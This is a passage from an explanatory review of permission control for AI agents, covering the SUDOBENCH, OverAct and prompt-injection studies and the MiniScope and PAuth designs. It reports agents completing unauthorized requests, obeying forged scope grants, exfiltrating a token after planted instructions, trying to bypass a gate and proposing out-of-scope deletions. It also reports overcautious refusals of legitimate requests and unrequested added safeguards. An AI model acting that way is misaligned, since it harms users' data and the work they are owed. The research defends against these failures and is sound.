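*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents obey a list of granted scopes. It uses 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, which is authorized in only one of them. In some pairs, the user's scopes differ. In others, the request comes from a document, and either the scopes or the document's author differs. A model passes a pair only if it acts on the authorized request and not on the other, so a model that always refuses scores zero. The table gives averages for ten models.

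| What the model received | Authorized requests completed | Unauthorized requests not carried out | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither scopes nor authors | 61.0% | 40.1% | 5.8% |
| Labels identifying each document's author | 63.2% | 54.4% | 20.1% |
| A list of scopes | 61.0% | 83.3% | 45.9% |
| Labels and scopes | 62.9% | 85.6% | 49.3% |
| Labels and scopes, plus an outside check | 62.9% | 100% | 62.9% |

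The list of scopes helped a great deal, but models that had it still carried out one in six unauthorized requests on average. Individual models erred in opposite directions. With both labels and scopes, GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused only 32% of unauthorized ones.

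An outside check that blocks forbidden calls can't make a model carry out permitted ones. In a sample of 500 failures on authorized requests, models refused in 22% of cases because the data seemed sensitive, without mentioning permissions. In another 12%, they claimed a permission was missing, with no basis in the scenario. Some failures came from the test itself, which stopped after five turns and didn't support every file an agent tried to open.

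Siu and colleagues tested the models in April and May 2026, using scenarios that never executed a tool call. Real agents may do worse in one respect. The researchers examined the code of four related open-source agent systems, including OpenClaw, and found that none gave the model a list of the user's permissions.

OverAct also compared five prompt instructions. A list of exactly the tools each task needed worked best. With it, agents used 0.96 times the necessary number of tools and still made 95% of the necessary calls. Having agents restate the user's intent first didn't reduce excess tool use. Letting them ask a clarifying question reduced tool use to 1.09 times the necessary number, but they then made only 74% of the necessary calls, partly because the test counted a question as doing nothing. When OverAct added unnecessary tools to the exact list, agents used them roughly in proportion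 to how many there were. A stated limit therefore has to be nearly exact, and whoever writes it must already know what the task needs.

Newer coding agents followed exact limits better still. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Qwen Code with Qwen 3.7 Max. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files in a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The reference answer allows deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's. On the most loosely worded requests, Claude Code and Qwen Code proposed out-of-scope actions 31% of the time and Codex 75%. The agents almost never did so when the request named its target.

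The researchers then added a sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and software component the agent was allowed to touch. In 384 new runs, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers derived the sentences from the reference answers, so the limits were as exact as possible, whereas an ordinary user might leave out the owner again.

### Resisting text that argues for more

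An agent that obeys a written limit may also obey a forged one. Siu and colleagues told ten models to trust only the labels that the surrounding software had added, then planted false authors and false scope grants in documents. The models followed the forgeries in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false scope grants. The forgeries were simple, and an attacker who could try many versions might succeed more often.

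Yang, Zhou and colleagues also ran their three agents on 244 cases from AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions that Shi and colleagues used for Progent. None of the actions recorded in these 732 runs was out of scope. In the Progent study, many attacks on unprotected agents had succeeded. However, the two studies used different sets of cases, and AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against them.

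Less familiar attacks still work sometimes. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, planted instructions in material that three coding agents had to read for their work. In 2 of 15 runs without outside protection, the agent sent an access token to an address in the planted text. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but one stolen token can cause serious damage.

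### What has improved

Agents have improved most clearly at staying within a stated limit. Models from spring 2026 carried out about a sixth of forbidden requests even when given a list of scopes, while the coding agents tested in the autumn proposed nothing out of scope. Part of this difference probably comes from the tests, since cleaning up files is unlike handling office requests, and the coding agents had limits written for each task. Agents also seem to resist well-known attacks better, although there is little evidence about new ones.

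Models show less sign of progress in recognizing what a task needs. In OverAct, DeepSeek's newer v4-Pro used 2.39 times the necessary number of tools. The older v3 used 1.18 times the necessary number, but it missed more of the necessary calls. Current models still err toward both too much access and too much caution. In Zhao and Lin's tests, two versions of Gemini 4 read protected records too early in about a third of the unauthorized cases. Two versions of GPT 6.2 rarely did that, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests. These mistakes are a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid writing permissions, because models are most reliable when someone has already worked out the limits.

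### Can instructions replace permissions?

The best argument for relying on the model is that it can follow limits no scope can express. A user can ask it to read this week's mail from the accountant, plus any older message the reply depends on. A mail provider can't filter for those older messages, but a model can read the accountant's question and look for the figure it refers to. A model can also decline a bad action that its permissions allow, such as sending the accountant a letter from the user's doctor.

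Siu and colleagues' source labels show the same advantage. When a document contains a request for an action, an outside check needs a record of which text led to the call, and ordinary agent software doesn't keep one. The model can read both the document and its label. With labels alone, models correctly handled 49.6% of the pairs in which only the author differed, up from 6.2%, which is a real improvement but still poor for a security control.

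The main argument against asking an agent to limit itself is that nothing outside the model stops a failure. Dhuri compared a 278-word rules file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests before they reach a service. In 90 steps behind the gate, agents tried to get past it three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file in place of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, no agent in these tests ran with the rules file but without the gate, so the tests don't show how much the file alone would have helped. In another test, also without a gate, a project file recommended an invented software package. No agent added the package in 15 runs with the rules file or in 15 runs with neither the rules file nor a neutral one, so that test doesn't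 show a benefit from the rules either.

Written rules can also conflict. Dhuri's file included one rule to do exactly what the task specified and another to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice. Codex followed the second rule even where the task didn't require it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents followed the task.

An agent that passes every test may still break its limits in use. If it breaks a limit in 0.8% of tasks, it has about a 5% chance of completing 384 test runs without a violation. At 20 tasks a day, that rate would mean a violation about once a week. This may be acceptable for an agent that tidies test files, but not for one that can delete a production database. Instructions also don't stop a thief who steals the token, as happened in the Context AI case, because the thief can use it without the agent.

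Some companies add a second model that approves or blocks each action. This helps only if the second model is given the limits. The checkers built into Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54% to 93% of the 143 out-of-scope actions that Yang, Zhou and colleagues recorded. Of these actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output, and switching to stronger models didn't improve the checkers' decisions. When the researchers gave the checkers the rules, they missed 8% to 26% of those 132. Anthropic's own checker missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

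An exact instruction is therefore worth adding wherever a service's permissions are too broad, but it is a poor substitute for a permission the service offers. Someone with an ordinary mailbox might reasonably tell a current model to read only the accountant's messages and accept that it will occasionally open other messages. A lawyer whose mailbox holds clients' letters should put a filter in front of the mailbox or keep the agent out of it.

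## MiniScope and PAuth: permissions worked out from the task

Agents keep to a limit best when it is exact, but few people will write an exact limit for every task. Two research systems try to work out the limit from the task itself. MiniScope (2025) keeps the scopes that services already offer and calculates which ones the agent's plan needs. PAuth (2026) doesn't use scopes. Instead, each service works out which calls the user's request implies, down to the amount and the payee, and refuses all others.

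The two designs reflect different views of what is wrong with today's permissions. MiniScope mostly helps when an agent holds scopes it doesn't need, while PAuth is for cases where even the smallest suitable scope allows too much.

### How MiniScope chooses scopes

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) starts from each service's public documentation, which lists the scopes that authorize each call. It arranges these scopes in a hierarchy, placing one scope above another if the first allows every call the second allows and at least one more.

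MiniScope then gives each scope a cost based on the number of calls it allows, and looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the agent's plan. Suppose an agent has to list a user's events, read the calendar's details and read the list of people who share it. An imaginary calendar service offers four scopes:

| Scope | List events | Read details | Read sharing list | Delete events | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
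| Event reader | Yes | No | No | No | 1 |
| Details reader | No | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| Sharing reader | No | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| Full control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 |

MiniScope considers the whole plan at once and picks "Event reader" and "Sharing reader", for a total of 3. A program that picked the narrowest scope for each call separately would choose the first three scopes, for a total of 4, although "Sharing reader" already covers the details.

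In symbols, let *x*ᵥ be 1 if MiniScope selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S*ᵢ be the set of scopes that allow call *i*. MiniScope minimizes

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that, for every call *i* in the plan, the sum of *x*ᵥ over the scopes in *S*ᵢ is at least 1. This is an integer linear program, a standard type of problem that ordinary software can solve quickly at this size. Real services need this kind of search because their scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, more than one branch of the hierarchy can authorize 24 of the 37 calls.

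The cost measure has two weaknesses. If a scope's cost is the number of calls it allows, adding up the costs counts shared calls twice. Two scopes that allow ten calls each, eight of them shared, together allow 12 different calls but have a total cost of 20, so MiniScope would choose a single scope that allows 15 instead. The measure also ignores which objects a scope covers. Google Calendar's scope for reading only public events allows more kinds of call than its general scope for reading events, so MiniScope ranks the public-only scope as broader. When several grants tie for smallest, MiniScope returns one of them. Xu notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best answer is unique.

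### MiniScope at work

MiniScope sits between the agent and the services and holds the user's credentials, which the agent never sees. A task goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a plan and submits it to MiniScope.
2. MiniScope calculates which scopes the plan needs beyond those the user has already granted.
3. The user sees the new scopes and chooses "Always allow", "Allow once", "Allow this session" or "Don't allow".
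4. The agent makes its calls. MiniScope checks each one against the granted scopes and forwards it with the real credentials if they allow it.

In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to answer an email about next week's event. The agent gets permission to read mail and opens the message, which contains an instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to request full access to Gmail. The user, who wanted only a reply, can see that something is wrong and refuse.

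In this example, the refusal also stops the reply, because the new plan combined sending and deleting in one request. The defense depends on the user noticing the word "delete" in a prompt, and the experiments on permission prompts suggest that many people wouldn't. MiniScope assumes that users make sound decisions about permissions.

### Results on ten applications

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with the published permissions of four Google services (Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Storage), Outlook's mail and calendar, and Slack, Dropbox, Notion and Zoom. Each service has between 32 and 247 calls. Because real users' requests are private, they had a language model invent requests, from single calls to tasks across three applications.

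The MiniScope paper compares its calculation with asking a language model to choose the scopes. Each model received the plan, the list of scopes for each call and an instruction to grant as little as possible. Proprietary models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the best set 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B, found it 20% to 34% of the time. Models did well on services like Dropbox, where each call has one obvious scope, and worse on Google's layered scopes. They did worst on tasks across several applications, where even GPT-5's answers differed from MiniScope's at least a third of the time.

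"Best" here means the lowest score on MiniScope's own measure, so no model could beat MiniScope in this comparison. The size of the models' errors is more informative. GPT-5's choices allowed on average only 3% to 12% more calls than MiniScope's, depending on the type of task, while Qwen3's allowed more than twice as many on tasks that involved several applications. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

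Even if they do, calculating the scopes is faster and cheaper than having a model choose them. On the most complex tasks, an agent took 4.91 seconds without any permission system, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds when GPT-5 chose the scopes. Zhu and colleagues put MiniScope's overhead at 1% to 6%, not counting the time the user spends answering prompts. Having GPT-5 choose the scopes added about six cents per request.

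To estimate how many prompts a user would see, the researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests with several kinds of user. One always chose "Always allow", one always chose "Allow once", one permanently allowed only reading, and a language model played a security-conscious user. They report prompts for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. That range evidently excludes the user who always chose "Always allow", who saw only a few prompts at the start. With about 500 requests in the simulation, the range works out to between one and three prompts a day. The security-conscious user saw a quarter as many prompts as with a system that asks about each kind of call separately. No real people took part, so the simulation can't show whether anyone would read the prompts.

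### Six connectors with more access than they needed

Zhu and colleagues also applied MiniScope to connectors, the ready-made links between an AI assistant and an outside service. For connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, they compared the permissions each one requested with the smallest set that its advertised tools required. Six connectors requested too much:

| Connector | Calls allowed by the requested permissions | Calls allowed by the smallest set |
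|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT: Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT: Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT: Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude: Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude: Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Google Calendar connectors had tools only for reading, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. Its Dropbox connector could see whom the user shared files with, which its tools didn't require. Claude's Drive connector also had tools only for reading but requested an optional scope for changing and deleting files. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested no extra permissions.

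These findings are from December 2025, and the connectors have changed since. For example, Claude can now send Gmail messages, so it needs broader permissions than before. The findings still support Zhu and colleagues' approach, because in all six cases the service already offered narrower permissions and the assistant's maker hadn't used them. MiniScope could have detected this from public documentation alone.

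Removing unnecessary scopes can still leave an agent with broad access. Even the smallest set of scopes for ChatGPT's Gmail connector allowed 32 kinds of call on the user's whole mailbox.

### Misuse within a granted scope

Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope can't stop an attack that stays within the granted scopes. A hidden instruction can make the agent use a different call that the same scope allows, or the expected call with different details. In the accountant errand, the scope for saving drafts also allows sending, so a malicious email could get the agent to send mail without a new permission prompt.

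MiniScope could be stricter, since it already checks every call. Zhu and colleagues suggest a later version could approve single calls, or read the plan and limit a Slack message to the recipient named there. They chose not to build this because they feared users would face too many detailed requests and approve them without reading. PAuth is meant to set equally narrow limits without those requests.

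### Why PAuth rejects scopes

A scope covers an action, such as "transfer", but a user who asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob has authorized that action only with those arguments, the amount and the recipient. PAuth concludes that any scope gives an agent more authority than its task needs. It argues that finer scopes can't solve this, because arguments combine in too many ways, amounts can take any value, and some values don't exist until the agent is partway through the task.

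The number of combinations isn't a serious obstacle. UK banks avoid needing a separate permission for every payee and amount by putting the payee and the maximum amount in separate fields of a consent, and Rich Authorization Requests bring the same idea to OAuth. A better argument for working permissions out from the task is that some values don't exist yet when the user approves a structured request, and the request's values are fixed at that point.

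Suppose a user tells an agent: "Pay Bob a quarter of my balance." A structured request could handle this in three ways, none of them quite right:

- The user approves a maximum, perhaps 500 dollars. The agent can then pay Bob any amount up to 500.
- The agent reads the balance, works out the amount and asks the user to approve exactly that. The permission is precise, but the user has to come back in the middle of the task and check the arithmetic.
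- The bank adds a field for a share of the balance. This works if the balance and the payment are at the same bank. A bank that makes the payment from one account can't see a balance held somewhere else.

PAuth is right that structured requests fall short when an argument depends on data from another service. But they work well when the payee and maximum amount are fixed, so the case against scopes is weaker for simple tasks than the paper suggests.

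### A quarter of 400 dollars

In PAuth, submitting a task authorizes exactly the calls that carrying it out faithfully requires. Every service involved receives the text of the task and has a language model turn it into a short program. Suppose the user's savings are at Bank A and the payment to Bob comes from an account at Bank B. The program might be:

```python
balance = bank_a.get_balance("savings")
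bank_b.transfer("Bob", balance / 4)
```

Ordinary code handles the remaining steps. It extracts a description of each expected call. PAuth calls this description a slice, a term borrowed from a method for isolating the parts of a program that affect a particular line. Bank A's slice is a request for the savings balance. Bank B's slice is a transfer to Bob of a quarter of the savings balance Bank A reports. Bank B doesn't yet know the amount, but its slice specifies how to calculate it.

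The agent then carries out the task:

1. It asks Bank A for the balance, and Bank A confirms that this call matches its slice.
2. Bank A returns an "envelope", which contains the number 400, a record that the number is the savings balance, and Bank A's digital signature.
3. The agent asks Bank B to transfer 100 dollars to Bob and attaches the envelope.
4. Bank B verifies the signature, checks that the envelope contains the value its slice refers to, divides 400 by 4 and compares the result with the requested amount. They match, so it makes the payment.

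The agent may have read a malicious email along the way, but Bank B doesn't rely on the agent's honesty:

| What the agent requests | Bank B's answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dollars to Bob, with the signed balance | Pays | A quarter of 400 is 100 |
| 400 dollars to Bob, with the signed balance | Refuses | The amount is wrong |
| 100 dollars to a stranger | Refuses | The task names Bob |
| 1,000 dollars to Bob, with a claimed balance of 4,000 | Refuses | Bank A never signed that balance |

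Bank B also has to make sure that the envelope is recent, because last month's balance would have a valid signature too.

Slices can include conditions. In the designers' example, the user wants to transfer a quarter of the balance only if the balance is above 1,000 dollars. The paying bank accepts a transfer of 300 dollars when the balance is 1,200, but would accept no transfer if the balance were 400.

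This could fix the main weakness of the bank consent for the electricity bill, which is that the bank can't see the bill. If the electricity company signed the amount of a 61-pound bill, a bank using PAuth would pay 61 pounds but refuse a request for 119. It would also refuse to pay anything toward a 150-pound bill. Letting the electricity company collect regular bills itself is simpler, so PAuth is more useful for one-off tasks that combine services with no existing arrangement between them.

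### 100 tasks and 634 forbidden calls

The PAuth paper tests the system on its own benchmark, AuthBench, which is different from the benchmark of the same name that Xu cites. It has 95 tasks adapted from AgentDojo, covering banking, Slack, travel and office work, and five new shopping tasks that involve several services. It also includes 634 forbidden calls, such as a transfer of 10,000 dollars to an attacker during a task to buy headphones. The agent made these calls whether or not a model would have fallen for the attack, so the test measured PAuth's checks and not the model's resistance to attack.

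PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 forbidden calls. GPT-4.1 wrote the programs. Three other models also wrote correct programs for parts of the benchmark, for 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task.

The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence for PAuth than the 100 accepted tasks. PAuth refuses any call that doesn't match a slice, and the researchers wrote each forbidden call to differ from the task, so blocking them is close to automatic once the program is right. In the accepted tasks, a mistake in a program would usually have made PAuth refuse a legitimate call. But if PAuth failed on 3% of such tasks, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing all 100.

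The researchers also made some AgentDojo tasks easier to interpret. These tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as a bill to pay, and the researchers moved those instructions into the request so that every task was complete from the start. This makes sense for a first test, but it excludes a common kind of task. In the Progent study's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email, and no service could work out the expected calls until someone had read the email.

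In the AgentDojo tests, a single program also supplied the slices for all the services in a task, whereas on the web each service would write its own. If Bank A's model interprets "my balance" as the available balance and Bank B's model includes pending payments, the envelope won't match the slice and Bank B will refuse a legitimate payment. The researchers built a demonstration with separate services, but it used imitation data, as did a later test with the open-source agent OpenClaw.

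### An unambiguous task and a careful reader

PAuth works only if the text of the task has one meaning, but even a simple request can be ambiguous. In the headphones task, the user tells the agent that if a particular pair costs under 150 dollars, it should add the pair to the cart and pay. The model's program applies the price limit to the headphones but pays the total of the cart. If a 500-dollar camera were already in the cart, PAuth would allow a payment for both. The designers counted this program as correct, and it is a reasonable reading of the request, but paying for the camera too would surprise most users.

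PAuth argues that errors by the language model are mostly harmless. A call has to match a slice exactly, so a random mistake is far more likely to block a good payment than to allow a bad one. After a wrong refusal, the user would see a question such as "Do you want to transfer 100 dollars to Bob?", which is easier to answer than a request for permission to make transfers. This argument is convincing for random mistakes, but it doesn't cover a misreading that the agent and the services share, which is more likely if they use similar models.

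Other people's text can also get into the request itself. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content is acted on with the user's authority. In PAuth, a user might paste an invoice into a request and write "pay this" without noticing a line about a $50 handling fee for another account. The services would treat that line as part of the task. MiniScope anticipates this problem and trusts the user's instructions but not everything in the prompt, because people paste in text that others wrote.

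Long conversations create another opening for a compromised agent. If a user writes "do the same for Anna", the services need a version of the request that makes sense without the earlier messages. PAuth proposes that the agent write a complete description of the task, which the user confirms before the task begins. But PAuth treats the agent as untrustworthy, and the agent would be writing the text that defines its own authority. A compromised agent could add a second payment, and only a user who read the description carefully would catch it. Confirming one description per task is better than answering a prompt for every call, but some volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved unsafe requests even with the best prompt.

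Some tasks can't become slices. The language for PAuth's programs allows calls to services, arithmetic, conditions and a few helper functions, such as finding the smallest item in a list. It has no way to describe writing a good reply to an accountant. A mail provider using PAuth could limit the agent to the accountant's messages from this week, which would be a big improvement on Gmail's permissions. But the provider couldn't derive the text of the draft from the request, so the user would have to dictate or approve it. PAuth fits payments and bookings much better than correspondence.

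### Where to trust a language model

Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope to keep language models out of permission decisions. They object to systems in which a separate model writes a policy for each task, because that model can also produce false information or be manipulated by an attacker, and it is not guaranteed to follow an instruction to grant as little as possible. The same objection applies to PAuth, a later system, because it relies on a model at every service.

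MiniScope doesn't entirely avoid the problem. It calculates scopes exactly, but from a plan written by the agent's model. If a hidden instruction adds an unnecessary step, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes for the wrong plan. In PAuth, the services use the user's words to work out which calls to expect, so an email that the agent reads later can't change those expectations. PAuth can get these calls wrong, but knowing which calls the user asked for often matters more than knowing which scopes a plan needs.

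Other researchers have tried approaches in between. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system that issues tokens with scopes chosen by how closely their meaning matches the task. The system keeps existing scopes but replaces MiniScope's calculation with a judgment about language, which could select the wrong scope because "archive the old invoices" is close in meaning to "delete the old invoices". In *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), the researchers avoided interpretation by writing down the permitted actions and resources for each task themselves. They put these in tokens and had the service check each call. One version, in which the token worked only with a matching cryptographic key, passed all eight planned checks, including one where the token was stolen without the key. Fairly ordinary tokens can therefore enforce the limits of a task, once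 somebody has decided what those limits are.

### Authority for one payment and standing limits

PAuth distinguishes between authority for a task and rules that apply to every task. A user might set a standing cap of 500 dollars per payment, which prevents very large losses but doesn't authorize any particular payment. If the user asks an agent to pay Bob 100 dollars, a compromised agent could send 499 dollars to a stranger without exceeding the cap. Authority for the task covers only the 100 dollars to Bob, and the agent has no reason to keep any access afterward.

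They compare this to an escrow company, which holds a home buyer's money until the agreed terms are met. Property regulations apply to every sale the company handles, but it releases a buyer's money to a particular seller only on that buyer's instructions.

The distinction is useful, although existing systems don't always fit it neatly. PAuth classes Progent with the standing rules, but Progent writes a new policy for each task. A UK bank consent can also serve either purpose. A consent with a maximum of 119.99 pounds, one payee and an expiry date this month is close to authority for a single bill, while one with a limit of 200 pounds a week for more than a year is a standing cap.

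Users need both kinds of limit, as PAuth acknowledges, because each catches errors the other misses. In the headphones example, PAuth would allow a payment of more than $600 for the full cart because that payment matches the program, but a standing cap of $500 would stop it.

### What services would have to change

| | MiniScope | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| What a service must do | Publish which scopes allow each call, as many already do | Run a language model, derive slices, sign its replies and verify other services' signatures |
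| What the user approves | Scopes | The text of the task |
| Can it stop an unneeded kind of call? | Yes, if no granted scope allows it | Yes |
| Can it stop a wrong amount or recipient? | No | Yes, if the program is right |
| Who could misuse a broad token? | Anyone who breaks into MiniScope | Nobody, if every service has adopted PAuth |
| What the service learns | The calls it receives | The whole task, and some data from other services |

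A company could start using MiniScope without asking Google or Slack for anything, but the services still accept the broad credentials behind it, as with other filters and proxies that sit in front of a service.

PAuth would need far more cooperation. Each service must know which calls the others offer so that its model can include them in the program it writes. Each service also pays to interpret every task itself. Users give up some privacy too. In the example with two banks, Bank B learns how much the user has saved at Bank A, whereas a structured request for 100 dollars would have revealed only that amount. The PAuth paper doesn't assume that every website will adopt the system. It suggests PAuth for highly sensitive services such as banks, and ordinary OAuth for services that handle little of value. For those in between, a company could run a proxy that applies PAuth's checks to its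 agents and uses OAuth tokens to reach the service.

Neither system is in commercial use. MiniScope is a research prototype, and Zhu and colleagues wrote it and the systems they compared it with in roughly 8,000 lines of Python. PAuth describes task-level authorization as a "long-term vision".

Companies can already use parts of the idea in their own applications with OpenFGA, software that stores and checks permissions. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization* explains how. An agent starts with no permissions, and each task gets its own, such as creating a ticket in one project. A permission can expire or stop working after a set number of calls, and a helper agent can get a new task with fewer permissions. When the task ends, the company deletes all its permissions. But the company's software has to decide which permissions each task gets, and *Task-Based Authorization* describes mapping a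 user's intent to the right permissions as an active area of research.
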